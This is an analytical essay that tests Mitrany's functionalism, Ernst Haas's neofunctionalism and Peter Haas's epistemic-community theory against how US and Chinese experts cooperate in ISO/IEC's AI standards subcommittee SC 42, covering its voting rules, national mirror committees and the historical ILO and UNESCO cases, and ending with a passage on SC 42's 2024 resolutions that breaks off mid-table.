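# Functionalist and epistemic-community theories of technical cooperation, applied to US and Chinese experts in AI standards committees

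## AI standards committees and the three theories in outline

American and Chinese engineers write standards for artificial intelligence together in international committees while their governments compete over the same technology. This raises the questions of whether engineers can cooperate despite their governments' rivalry and whether that cooperation matters outside the committees. Decades ago, scholars of international relations asked similar questions about river commissions, health offices and the European coal and steel industries. Three of their theories give a broadly hopeful answer: David Mitrany's functionalism, Ernst Haas's neofunctionalism and Peter Haas's account of epistemic communities.

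The main committee in this case is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1. JTC 1 is the joint information technology committee of two standards organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, according to the subcommittee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The secretariat went to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which recruited US experts through a notice titled *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

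In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating countries and six published standards, by ISO's count. iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* gave the number of standards as 45 in the spring of 2026. Relations between Washington and Beijing were poor for most of that time, but JTC 1 held its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu, China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). The list for the next plenary, in São Paulo in May 2026, includes both China and the United States as participating members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

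### What a standard is

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to name, build, measure or manage something. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes ideal standards as voluntary, based on consensus and developed mostly by people in industry, who know the problem. Standards range from general to very detailed. The US federal standard for children's car seats is more than 18,000 words long and gives the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes.

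SC 42's best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets no level of accuracy or safety that an AI model must reach. An organisation that follows it has to adopt a policy on AI, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what the audit turns up. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, and a customer abroad can ask for the certificate instead of inspecting the supplier. China has adopted this standard, along with SC 42's standard on AI terminology, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). (SESEC is a post through which European standards bodies follow Chinese standardisation.)

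Nobody has to comply with such a document, which is why Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, class standards as "soft law". American and Chinese companies still have reasons to care what a standard says. A legislature can write it into law, a court can treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and a government department can require it of suppliers. World Trade Organization rules also restrict a country's freedom to depart from international standards in order to keep imports out. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, add that a standard can raise the value of the patents it draws on and favour one firm's products over another's.

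### How a proposal becomes a standard

SC 42 works under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first common rulebook for both organisations and replaced a separate supplement for JTC 1. It took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) had announced.

Each country has one national body, which is ANSI for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. A national body that wants to participate fully in a committee becomes a participating member, or P-member, and must vote. One that joins as an observing member receives the documents and may comment.

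To propose an international standard for testing AI agents, SAC would fill in a form, explain why the standard is needed, nominate a project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and enough of those in favour promise experts to do the work, which means at least five in a committee with 17 or more P-members. In a committee of that size, a Chinese or American proposal ordinarily fails unless four other members promise experts, even if it has the votes.

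A working group then does the drafting. P-members appoint its experts one by one, but under the rules the experts "act in a personal capacity", not as their country's representatives. The group works by consensus, and its convenor and the project leader must set aside any national position.

When the experts agree on a text, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft, and national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must answer every comment and may go through several drafts before the chair, who has no vote, judges that the P-members have reached consensus. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without sustained opposition on a matter of substance from an important part of the interests concerned. Under the rules, however, sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide whether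 the draft advances.

All national bodies, whether or not they belong to the committee, then vote on the enquiry draft over 12 weeks. The draft has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count. If 30 P-members and 10 other national bodies vote, and 22 of the P-members vote in favour, the draft passes the two-thirds test. It still fails if the remaining eight P-members and three of the other bodies vote against it, because 11 negative votes out of 40 are more than a quarter. In a ballot of this size, a country needs ten others to vote with it to block a standard, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone.

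If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the committee can revise it and put a final draft to a six-week vote with the same two tests, after which the central office has six weeks to publish. A project that has not reached this final vote within 36 months lapses unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. A technical report, which contains information but no requirements, needs only a simple majority of P-members.

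A national body's negative vote on a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary takes the matter up with the national body, and an unresolved dispute goes to a higher board. A government that disliked a draft for strategic reasons would therefore have to find engineering reasons for its national body to submit. Since a politically motivated objection would take the same form as any other, it is impossible to tell from ballots and comments alone whether politics has entered a committee.

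### Countries, individuals and governments as members

ISO and IEC write AI standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association headquartered in the United States, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, each have their own AI standards programme too. These bodies differ most in who counts as a member.

Delimatsis and his co-authors class ISO, IEC and ITU as bodies based on "national representation". In ITU, the national position means the interest of the state, and ministries take part directly. In ISO and IEC, by contrast, it mainly means what a country's industry has agreed on. Companies can also join ITU's work as "sector members", and an assembly appoints the chairs of its study groups, taking geographical balance into account.

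IEEE is a different type of body, which Delimatsis and colleagues call a "democracy of experts". Individual engineers join, argue and vote without going through a national body, so a Chinese engineer can help write an IEEE standard without China having any position on it. This cannot happen in an ISO ballot. IEEE also runs projects in which the members are companies or other organisations with one vote each.

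Governments are therefore most involved in the work of ITU and least involved in that of IEEE, with SC 42 somewhere in between. These differences are easy to exaggerate, though. Delimatsis and colleagues also observe that under each of these models most participants are employees sent by companies, and that one person may have obligations to an employer, to fellow engineers and to the profession at once. The three bodies are also formally linked. ISO lists both IEEE and ITU as liaisons to SC 42, which allows them to propose projects, nominate experts and comment on drafts, but not to vote.

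### The American and Chinese mirror committees

A national body relies on a mirror committee to decide how to vote. This is a domestic group that follows the international committee, prepares the country's comments and nominates its experts.

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) administers the American mirror committee for SC 42 (ANSI, 2025). A trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, runs INCITS. A participants' list from April 2024, in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, has about forty names, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Lockheed Martin, John Deere, two universities and a small charity concerned with existential risk. The government has several seats, including those of the State Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Futurewei,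 the American research arm of the Chinese company Huawei, is also on the list. The officers listed on INCITS's *AI* page come from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

Members, including the government, pay to take part. In June 2026 NIST announced that it intended to buy a one-year INCITS membership from the trade association, covering the AI committee among others (NIST 2026). This fits the description of the American system as a whole in *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry 2024), in which industry leads and the government acts as convenor and as one interested party.

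China's mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, has its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 the committee had 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups. SC 42's international register listed 106 of its experts, 23 of whom it had recruited in 2024. Kerry calls the Chinese system state-driven because SAC and the ministries direct it under the Communist Party's leadership, but he adds that the state's agencies organise others, primarily companies, to do the drafting.

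In both countries, employers pay for much of an expert's time and travel. Public funds cover the rest, through the salaries of NIST's scientists in the United States and the Beijing institute's staff in China. SESEC does not break down who pays for the 106 Chinese experts, so the Chinese state's share is uncertain.

The difference in size matters less than it may seem, because China and the United States each have one vote in SC 42, whether their mirror committees have forty members or six hundred. Size can matter in the working groups, where those with more people available can write more of the text, but the rules let SC 42 cap how many experts each country appoints.

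A participating member also loses influence if it becomes an observer. It can still vote on enquiry drafts and final drafts, but it can no longer vote on new projects or appoint experts to the working groups. Two governments that distrust each other therefore both have a selfish reason to keep participating, so attendance alone is weak evidence of goodwill.

### High politics, low politics and the three theories

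Writers on international relations often divide state activity into high politics, meaning security and national power, and low politics, meaning welfare, trade and technical matters. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, made the distinction famous in a 1966 essay on Western Europe, "Obstinate or Obsolete?". He accepted that European states handled a good deal of economic business jointly, but denied that this cooperation would extend to defence and foreign policy, because a state would rather rely on itself in vital matters than risk an outcome it could not control.

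Standards for screw threads or paper sizes fit easily within low politics. AI standards are harder to classify. Kerry notes that the United States, China and the European Union have each made standards part of their strategies for AI and other critical technologies, even though some AI standards, such as glossaries of machine-learning terms, look as harmless as paper sizes. AI standards also raise questions that are not purely technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks, for example, whether a dataset being "representative" is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Engineers can settle the mathematics among themselves, but they have no special authority over the legal and moral questions, and governments may well want a say in those.

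The three theories disagree about what can cross the line between low and high politics, and how.

**Functionalism** is the theory of David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain and published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He held that peace grows from international bodies that each perform one practical task and are run by people competent in it. He believed that states which come to depend on these bodies will have less and less to fight over.

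**Neofunctionalism** is a revision of functionalism by Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, who based it on the early European Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Cooperation on one task creates pressure for cooperation on others, a process he called spillover, but it spreads only because interest groups and officials see an advantage in extending it to new areas.

**The theory of epistemic communities** comes from Peter Haas, who set it out in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests for valid knowledge and a policy aim. When governments are unsure what to do, they turn to such experts, whose advice can change what the governments want.

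Ernst Haas and Peter Haas were father and son, and readers sometimes conflate them. Ernst attributed cooperation to organised interests pursuing their own advantage, whereas Peter attributed it to shared knowledge.

### Three separate claims

People who call AI standards a bridge between Washington and Beijing may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most modest claim is that American and Chinese experts cooperate in committee by drafting, correcting and approving documents together. Meeting records, lists of project leaders and ballots can confirm this.

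Insulation is the claim that this work continues undisturbed when relations between the governments worsen. Testing it means checking whether the work itself changed after a political shock, such as a new export control. Full attendance while relations are poor is not enough evidence, because a government can let the meetings continue and still change who goes, who pays or what they may discuss.

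The boldest claim is that cooperation among experts affects governments, either by improving relations between their states or by changing what the states want. What happens inside a committee cannot prove this. The evidence would have to be a decision in Washington or Beijing that came out differently because of what the engineers had done together.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. Experts may cooperate because both governments have told them to, which is cooperation without insulation. Politicians may leave a committee alone because they think its work is unimportant, in which case it is insulated but there is little reason to expect an effect. Mitrany's theory needs all three claims to be true, but they are in tension, because the more insulated a committee is from politics, the harder it is to see how its good habits would spread to heads of government. Neither Ernst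 Haas's theory nor Peter Haas's requires insulation. Ernst Haas expected lobbies and officials to get involved as the stakes rose, and Peter Haas's experts have to be close to power for anyone to take their advice.

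## Mitrany's functionalism: keeping technical work apart from politics

David Mitrany wrote the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* during the Second World War, when many people in Britain were planning for the peace. Born in Bucharest in 1888, he studied at the London School of Economics, wrote for the *Manchester Guardian* and held a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. When war broke out he returned to London and joined a Foreign Office study group, which he left in 1942, as Rosenboim recounts in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013). The pamphlet came out in 1943 and gave few practical details. Mitrany (1948) wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." He worried that reformers would keep arguing over perfect constitutions while nobody built anything.

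### Why neither a league nor a federation

In a league such as the League of Nations, states stay fully independent and promise by treaty to act together against an aggressor. Mitrany thought such promises would fail, because a state's willingness to enforce a pact is weaker than its immediate interests. *Tales of Function and Form* (Steffek, 2011) reports that he had made this point in practical terms in 1925, arguing that sanctions hurt some members far more than others and that a small country sharing a long border with the boycotted state may be unable to bear them. Mitrany also objected that a league does little except keep states from fighting. He wanted to bring them "actively together" in work that their people needed.

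Federation was the popular alternative. The British organisation Federal Union had prominent supporters, and the American journalist Clarence Streit was campaigning for a union of democracies. Mitrany shared the federalists' fear of the nation-state but thought a federation would reproduce its faults on a larger scale. Neighbours may not have common interests, so a federation based on geography could be unstable. One based on ideology would depend on its members continuing to understand democracy in the same way, and it could break up if one of them changed its system of government.

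Mitrany's scheme requires only that China and the United States share a problem. A regional or ideological federation would not suit them, because they are neither neighbours nor ideological partners.

### Bodies that follow tasks

Mitrany proposed that when several countries share a need none can meet alone, they set up a body with only the powers necessary to meet it. The task would also determine the body's membership. A railway authority might cover a continent, a shipping authority would have to span several, and an aviation authority would need to be worldwide. The result would be many overlapping bodies with different memberships and no world government above them.

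Mitrany's favourite example was the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Tennessee River and its tributaries drain parts of seven American states, and no single state could control the floods. In 1933 Congress created one public corporation for the whole basin to build dams, keep the river navigable and sell electricity. The seven states kept their borders, courts and schools. Mitrany concluded that an authority can work across boundaries without redrawing them or rewriting a constitution. The example offers less support for cooperation between countries, because the seven states already belonged to a federation. Congress could create the authority, fund it and overrule a reluctant state, but no institution has that power over China and the United States.

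The old unions for telegraph and post are better precedents, since independent states founded them. The International Telegraph Union, now the ITU, dates from 1865, and the Universal Postal Union from 1874. Before then, the price of sending a letter abroad depended on its route and on separate treaties between pairs of countries. The 1874 treaty made its members a single postal territory, in which each kept the postage it collected and delivered the others' letters. In lectures published in 1933, Mitrany said that governments had entered into such agreements "more forced than willing", but in doing so had discovered that their interests were connected. According to Steffek, Mitrany considered this change of outlook perhaps the most important discovery of the previous hundred years.

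In 1948 Mitrany described functional bodies as having "technical self-determination", meaning that the nature of a task shows how large the body should be and what powers it needs. A flood-control authority has to cover the whole river basin and be able to open and close the dams, but it doesn't need a policy on schools. If the task changes, the body can change with it without a constitutional dispute. Its members need not be equal, either. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, reserved ten of the 28 government seats on its governing body for states "of chief industrial importance".

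The phrase covers two ideas: that a technical task determines the area an authority must cover, and that it determines what the authority should do. The first is much more plausible. A river basin determines the area of a flood authority, but when the dams are full, someone still has to decide whose fields to flood, even after engineers have calculated the consequences of each choice.

SC 42 only partly fits Mitrany's design. It covers a single subject and has no power except to publish documents, as he would have wished. But its members are countries, so IEEE, whose members are individuals, is closer to his model.

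### How habits and loyalties are supposed to shift

Mitrany expected nationalism to weaken as people grew used to services from international bodies, not because anyone argued them out of it. Eventually, what he called a "spreading web of international activities and agencies" would lie over the old political divisions. Borders would remain but matter less and less.

This could happen through dependence or through attachment. A government that depends on a common postal system or river authority loses something if it breaks with its partners, and the loss grows with each new common body. Attachment would develop because people value whoever meets their needs. They would transfer some of their loyalty from the state to the agencies that served them, and the officials who ran those agencies would come to think of the common task before their own country's advantage.

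An AI standards committee could plausibly create dependence. A company that has built its procedures around ISO/IEC 42001, and whose foreign customers ask for the certificate, would lose money if the standard split into American and Chinese versions. Attachment is far less likely, since hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of SC 42. Any change in loyalties from working together there would be limited to a few hundred experts.

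Functionalists had some evidence of how experts behave when they work together continuously. In the First World War, the Allied Maritime Transport Council shared out scarce shipping among the Western Allies. Mitrany knew the 1921 account by Arthur Salter, a British official who worked for the council. Diplomats lacked the necessary knowledge and ministers came only for a day or two, so the work fell to some twenty standing committees of specialists. Salter believed that specialists should discuss policy "before it has been formed and formulated in their respective countries", because they could settle a question on its merits if no government had yet committed itself to a position. But Salter's specialists served governments that were fighting the same enemy. His account shows less than Mitrany needed, only that experts can run a complicated operation together once their governments agree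 on its purpose.

SC 42 also partly reverses Salter's order, because the mirror committees prepare national positions on a text before it is final.

### Private firms and the post at Unilever

Mitrany would not have considered it a defect that most people in AI standards committees work for companies. From October 1943 until 1960 he advised Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch maker of soap and margarine, on international affairs. Its vice-chairman, Paul Rykens, offered him the job, having written to him in March 1943 about the place of business in *A Working Peace System*. Mitrany insisted on earning no more than he would have at a university. He attended board meetings, wrote reports on regions where the company had interests and discussed its Indian investments with the prime minister of Bikaner. In a letter to a friend he called such work "a real form of public service".

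Rosenboim argues that scholars have overlooked this post's importance for understanding the theory. Mitrany wanted governments to learn from international companies, which he thought already organised work across borders around a practical purpose and relied on people who knew the subject. He imagined that public bodies would first adopt the methods of private enterprise and then, once reformed, regulate private enterprise locally and worldwide.

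Unilever had owners in two countries and customers in most others, so it had good reason to want borders to matter less. Some companies with experts in AI committees are in a similar position, since a firm that sells the same software in fifty countries would rather meet one standard than fifty. But Lockheed Martin, which was on the American mirror committee's list in 2024, makes most of its money from the US government. Companies also compete with one another, and an engineer may defend a method because her employer has already built it into a product. Mitrany expected experts to care about the task itself, but company employees may not put it above their employer's interests, even if they put it above their nationality.

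### Separability and priority

The American political scientist Inis Claude set out the best-known objection to functionalism in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), a textbook on international organisation. He thought functionalism depended on two assumptions, which he called separability and priority. Separability means that governments can detach economic, social and technical problems from political ones and work on them in a setting where they set their quarrels aside. Priority means that they can and should take up these problems first, while the political disputes are unsettled.

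Claude doubted both. A standard for testing face-recognition systems illustrates the trouble with separability. Engineers can measure how often a system mistakes one person for another and how often it fails to recognise someone, but reducing one error usually increases the other. Engineering cannot settle the choice between them, which depends on whether one is more afraid of arresting the innocent or of missing the guilty.

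States may cooperate on technical matters only after their political relations have improved, which is the reverse of the order Mitrany supposed. Soviet membership of the ILO follows this pattern. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and Moscow resumed active participation in the ILO only in 1954, the year after Stalin's death, when tensions with the West were easing.

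Development finance looks like an easier case for functionalism, since poor countries clearly needed capital and economists could estimate how much, but the origins of two of the bodies that provided it are awkward for Mitrany. Sewell (1966), in *Functionalism and World Politics*, examined the World Bank, its two affiliates for private investment and for cheap loans, and the United Nations Special Fund. In the 1950s, poorer countries campaigned for a large fund under the United Nations, where each state has one vote. The United States and other rich countries, which would have had to pay for it, refused. In 1958 they accepted the Special Fund, which mostly paid for surveys and training, and in 1960 they put cheap lending under the World Bank, where votes depend largely on money contributed. The need for capital did not determine the form of these bodies, because the donors chose one that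 left them in control.

### What happened in ten technical organisations

Politics can shape how an organisation is founded without affecting its daily work. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *Politicization of International Technical Organizations* (August 1975) examined whether this was true of ten organisations, including the ITU, the Universal Postal Union, the World Health Organization and the ILO. The study drew on meeting records, press reports and interviews with the American officials who dealt with these bodies.

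Many officials at first told the analysts that politics was a serious problem in their organisation, but often could not give examples of programmes or budgets it had disrupted. The analysts distinguished rhetorical politicisation, meaning hostile speeches and resolutions, from substantive politicisation, meaning damage to the work. They found plenty of rhetoric but little damage, except in the ILO. At the World Health Organization, Arab delegates denounced Israel every year and Cuban delegates raised the status of Puerto Rico, and everyone planned for it. One conference reserved its last two days for political debate, after the technical business was done.

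This is good evidence that technical work can continue amid open hostility, but it comes almost entirely from officials of one country, who judged the organisations mainly by their usefulness to the United States. The analysts' explanations for the calm also make the finding hard to apply to AI. They credited American expertise, good American relations with the permanent staff, and most poorer countries' lack of people who could contest the details. China has plenty of such people in SC 42 and could contest the details of a standard if Beijing wanted to.

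The analysts did not think technical cooperation had much effect on foreign policy. Technical bodies came closest to the functionalist ideal for a short time in the 1960s, which the study calls "an aberration, not a norm". In the early Cold War, politics had paralysed technical work much more severely. The analysts thought it more natural for political tensions to spread into technical bodies than for cooperation to spread out of them.

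### The American withdrawals from the ILO and UNESCO

The ILO was never a purely technical body. The victors of 1919 founded it partly because they were afraid that revolution would spread from Russia. Each country sends two government delegates, one from employers and one from workers, and together they adopt conventions on such matters as forced labour and safety at work. (Ernst Haas made the ILO the subject of a long study of his own.)

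Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, traces the American departure to a dispute over staff. In 1970 the ILO's new director-general appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his assistants, and Congress halved that year's American contribution. In 1974 the annual conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and breaches of trade-union rights before any expert body had examined the charges. The next year it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the American delegation walked out.

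In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, gave the required two years' notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO). He complained that governments controlled many of the supposedly independent worker and employer delegates, that the ILO applied its human-rights standards selectively, that it condemned countries without due process and that it had become too political. The last complaint was functionalist, since Kissinger wanted the ILO to improve working conditions and leave relations between states to the United Nations. In May 1976 Washington told all its diplomatic posts to urge other governments to show the same restraint, according to the State Department's *Issues of Representation in International Organizations*.

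Other members were not persuaded. In June 1977 the conference voted 134 to 2 for a rule to screen out political resolutions unrelated to the ILO's work, but 219 delegates abstained and the rule failed for lack of a quorum. The technical work was still continuing despite the dispute, and the same conference adopted conventions on nursing staff and on air pollution, noise and vibration at work.

The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) on 6 November 1977. In his *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*, President Carter (1977) offered to return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures". The ILO lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff and programmes. The United States rejoined in 1980, and Carter's *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*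 lists reduced politicisation among the reasons.

Politicisation doesn't explain this decision very well. Beigbeder points out that the United States stayed in the World Health Organization and UNESCO in 1977, although both had also become politicised. He attributes the difference mainly to domestic politics, especially to George Meany, the strongly anti-communist head of the American trade-union federation. A technical body can therefore lose a member because of a domestic campaign that has little to do with the quality of the body's work.

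At the end of December 1983 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave UNESCO. A State Department spokesman, quoted in *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw*, said that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with", was hostile to the free market and the free press, and spent without restraint. The word "extraneously" implies that education, science and culture have a non-political core. That was in dispute, since members disagreed over how far governments should control the flow of news, a question no expert could have settled for them.

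### How functionalists can reply

A functionalist might reasonably say that labour rights and the press were poor tests of technical cooperation, and that the post and the weather are better ones. But this narrows the theory. If technical work can be kept apart from politics only on subjects that governments care little about, functionalism offers no way to bring rivals together over a technology that both consider vital.

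A better reply is that people maintain the separation, much as judges maintain impartiality, so it need not be a natural property of the subject. Steffek treats functionalism less as an academic theory than as a way of justifying the authority of technical organisations. On this view, the rules matter more than the subject. The conference kept politics separate by saving its last two days for it, and ISO/IEC does so by requiring experts to act in a personal capacity and objections to be technical. Such rules work while the members find them useful, but they can't stop a government that has decided to break them.

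Mitrany may also have claimed less than his critics thought. Imber (1984), in *Re-reading Mitrany*, finds a more conservative and realistic view of sovereignty in Mitrany's main works than most critics had allowed. Mitrany accepted that states have national interests, and looked for ways around sovereignty without attacking it directly. Rosenboim agrees that he envisioned states remaining powerful and sovereign, with international agencies doing some jobs beside them. Steffek, however, believes that Mitrany wanted to overcome the nation-state altogether. The two may disagree because Steffek relies heavily on the 1933 lectures, which attack the "pagan worship of political frontiers", while Rosenboim is writing about the 1940s.

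The cautious reading of Mitrany makes his theory easier to defend. If a government only lends power to a body for a particular task, it can take that power back, so the American withdrawals are not very surprising. But this reading also weakens the theory's account of peace, because a state that can always take its power back can still go to war.

### Rule by experts

Critics also complain that functionalism is undemocratic. Mitrany left the decisions in his agencies to competent people and did not provide for anyone to elect them. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, accepts part of this criticism. Experts cannot rank needs without taking sides, so people who lose out may see the result as imposed by officials they cannot remove.

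Theiler nevertheless thinks that functionalism can do without rule by experts. Its basic idea is that institutions work best when their shape follows their task, so some tasks suit a special agency better than a state. This does not require experts to run the agency, and the people it serves could govern it democratically. Theiler argues that people can become committed to meeting shared needs by democratic means even without a deep shared identity. Mitrany took a small step in this direction in a 1954 essay, where he welcomed the right of private associations to be heard at the United Nations, though this right is much weaker than a vote.

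If Theiler is right, a democratic functional agency would have open political disputes inside it. This answers the democratic complaint but gives up the freedom from such disputes that was supposed to let rivals work together. On the American mirror committee for SC 42, companies held most of the seats in 2024, and people whom an AI system might refuse a loan or a job had no obvious representative. Adding representatives for them would give the committee a better claim to speak for the public, but would probably make it harder for members to agree.

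### Predictions that could fail

Mitrany gave no timetable for the growth of new loyalties, so it is hard to say what would refute his claim about peace. His account of technical work has more immediate implications that can be tested against the record of AI committees.

If technical work is separate from politics, it should continue through political crises, with American and Chinese experts starting projects and finishing drafts at about the same rate as before. The prediction fails if joint projects stall, a country leaves, or the committee drops the subjects that matter most to the two governments.

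On a disputed clause, experts should also divide by technical view rather than nationality, with Americans and Chinese on both sides. National ballots are a poor test of this because they hide disagreement within a country. Comments and arguments in the working groups are a better test, provided one also knows who employs the speakers. Two engineers from rival countries may agree because the evidence convinced them both, or because their companies sell similar products.

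Finally, functionalism predicts that governments will stay out of technical work. Government bodies take part in both mirror committees, which already counts against the strict version of this prediction. Mitrany's more cautious version allows governments to pay for the work and choose its general purpose, as Congress did for the Tennessee Valley. That version would be wrong if governments told experts which technical answer to support or decided which foreigners the experts could talk to.

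## How US and Chinese experts behave inside AI standards committees

Functionalists assume that experts from rival countries will cooperate if they share a practical task. Some evidence from AI standards supports this. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations. Governments are much less willing to work together on ethical AI standards in international organisations.

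She explains the difference by three variables: the actors who belong to an organisation, the issues it deals with and the "games" its members play, meaning situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others choose. Two meetings about face recognition could differ in all three. Engineers choosing a common way to count a system's mistakes may each prefer their own company's method, but almost any common method suits all of them better than none. If diplomats discuss whether the police should use such systems at all, some of their governments may prefer to have no agreement.

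If engineers agree on technical matters and governments disagree on ethical ones, the difference could be due to either the people or the subject, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary, and it describes the situation in 2023 or earlier.

SC 42's engineers also deal with some ethical subjects, which allows a small check on whether such subjects divide American and Chinese experts. At its first meeting, in Beijing in 2018, SC 42 resolved to include societal concerns in its work, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). In October 2024 its plenary in Versailles considered a proposal for a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that Germany and the United Kingdom objected and that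 Australia and Brazil abstained. The proposal passed without opposition from the United States or China. Ethical subjects therefore don't always divide Americans from Chinese, at least when engineers handle them. But this was an easy case, since people can agree on how to document ethical implications without agreeing on which ones are acceptable.

### Who runs SC 42

Americans formally hold both top posts in SC 42. Wael William Diab, an American appointee, has chaired the committee since it began, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. The committee manager, Heather Benko, comes from ANSI.

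Diab chairs the committee on an American nomination, but he works for a Chinese-owned company. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) describes him as a vice president of Futurewei Technologies, which ITU describes as a US subsidiary of Huawei. As chair, he judges whether the members have reached consensus. Huawei is under American export restrictions, which have affected standards bodies, as Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia Whitaker note in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023). ANSI nevertheless reported with evident pride that Diab had made a list of leading people in AI policy.

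Posts below the chair are spread widely among countries. The 2025 business plan lists 19 positions, including the convenors of five working groups and of several joint groups with other committees. American and Irish experts held four positions each, and a Chinese expert held one. David Boyd of the United States convened the working group on data, and Ning Sun of China convened the one on computational approaches, which covers topics such as how to measure a model's performance.

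Project editors have more direct influence on a text than convenors do, since they maintain the draft and write in the changes the group has agreed. At Versailles, SC 42 renewed 27 editors' appointments. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and South Korea had three. The United States and China had two each, and Stephen Kwan held both American appointments. This isn't a complete list of editors, but it doesn't suggest that the United States and China have divided the committee between them.

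The Chinese editors worked on substantive subjects. Xiaoqi Cao edited a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and Takashi Egawa, a Japanese expert, was editing guidance on human oversight that builds on that specification. Ruiqi Li edited a standard on knowledge engineering, which means building systems that store facts in a form software can reason with.

The series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, gives a better idea of how the two countries' experts fit into a common programme. Different countries' experts have led different parts:

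- a Japanese editor worked on the measures of data quality;
- China led the part on the process for managing it, according to Fu Lili (付丽丽, 2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper;
- a Korean editor worked on governance;
- Kwan edited the part on displaying data quality visually.

These parts have to use the same terms and fit together, so the experts can't write them in isolation. Fu also reports a claim by Fan Kefeng, vice president of the institute that runs China's mirror committee, that European bodies have adopted the Chinese-led part as an important technical reference for checking compliance. Fan has an obvious interest in the standard's success, but he was proud that foreigners were using a common document and did not present it as a Chinese alternative.

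SC 42's plans and resolutions give each person's country but not their employer. This is a serious gap because two people from different countries may work for the same company. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with standards experts, reports that very little public information exists on who proposes and drafts standards. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. Each country has one vote, so a company can gain influence over several votes this way. Diab's case is unusual only in that his employer and its owner are both easy to identify.

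### A joint project and five American objections

The clearest documented case of Americans and Chinese sharing a task dates from April 2024, when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 met in Seoul. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records support for Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as joint editors of a proposed standard. It would cover how to measure AI performance in classification (sorting things into known categories), regression (predicting a number), clustering (finding groups in data) and recommendation (suggesting what somebody might want).

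Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure. If ten of a thousand medical scans show a tumour, a system that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but finds no tumours, so engineers also count how many tumours a system finds and how many of its alarms are false. A standard can specify which of these figures a company must report and how to calculate them, so buyers can compare products. No country objected to the proposal or abstained. The 2025 business plan lists performance measurement among the existing projects of the Chinese-convened working group.

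SC 42 passed 68 resolutions at its two plenaries in 2024, and ten of them drew at least one objection. The United States objected to five of the ten, each of which asked the committee manager to start a ballot on a new project.

| Proposed subject | Plenary | Proposed editor's country | Countries objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight AI systems | Seoul | South Korea | United States |
| Describing machine-learning models | Versailles | China | United Kingdom, United States |
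| Removing identifying details from training data | Versailles | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | Versailles | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Quality of generative AI's output | Versailles | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

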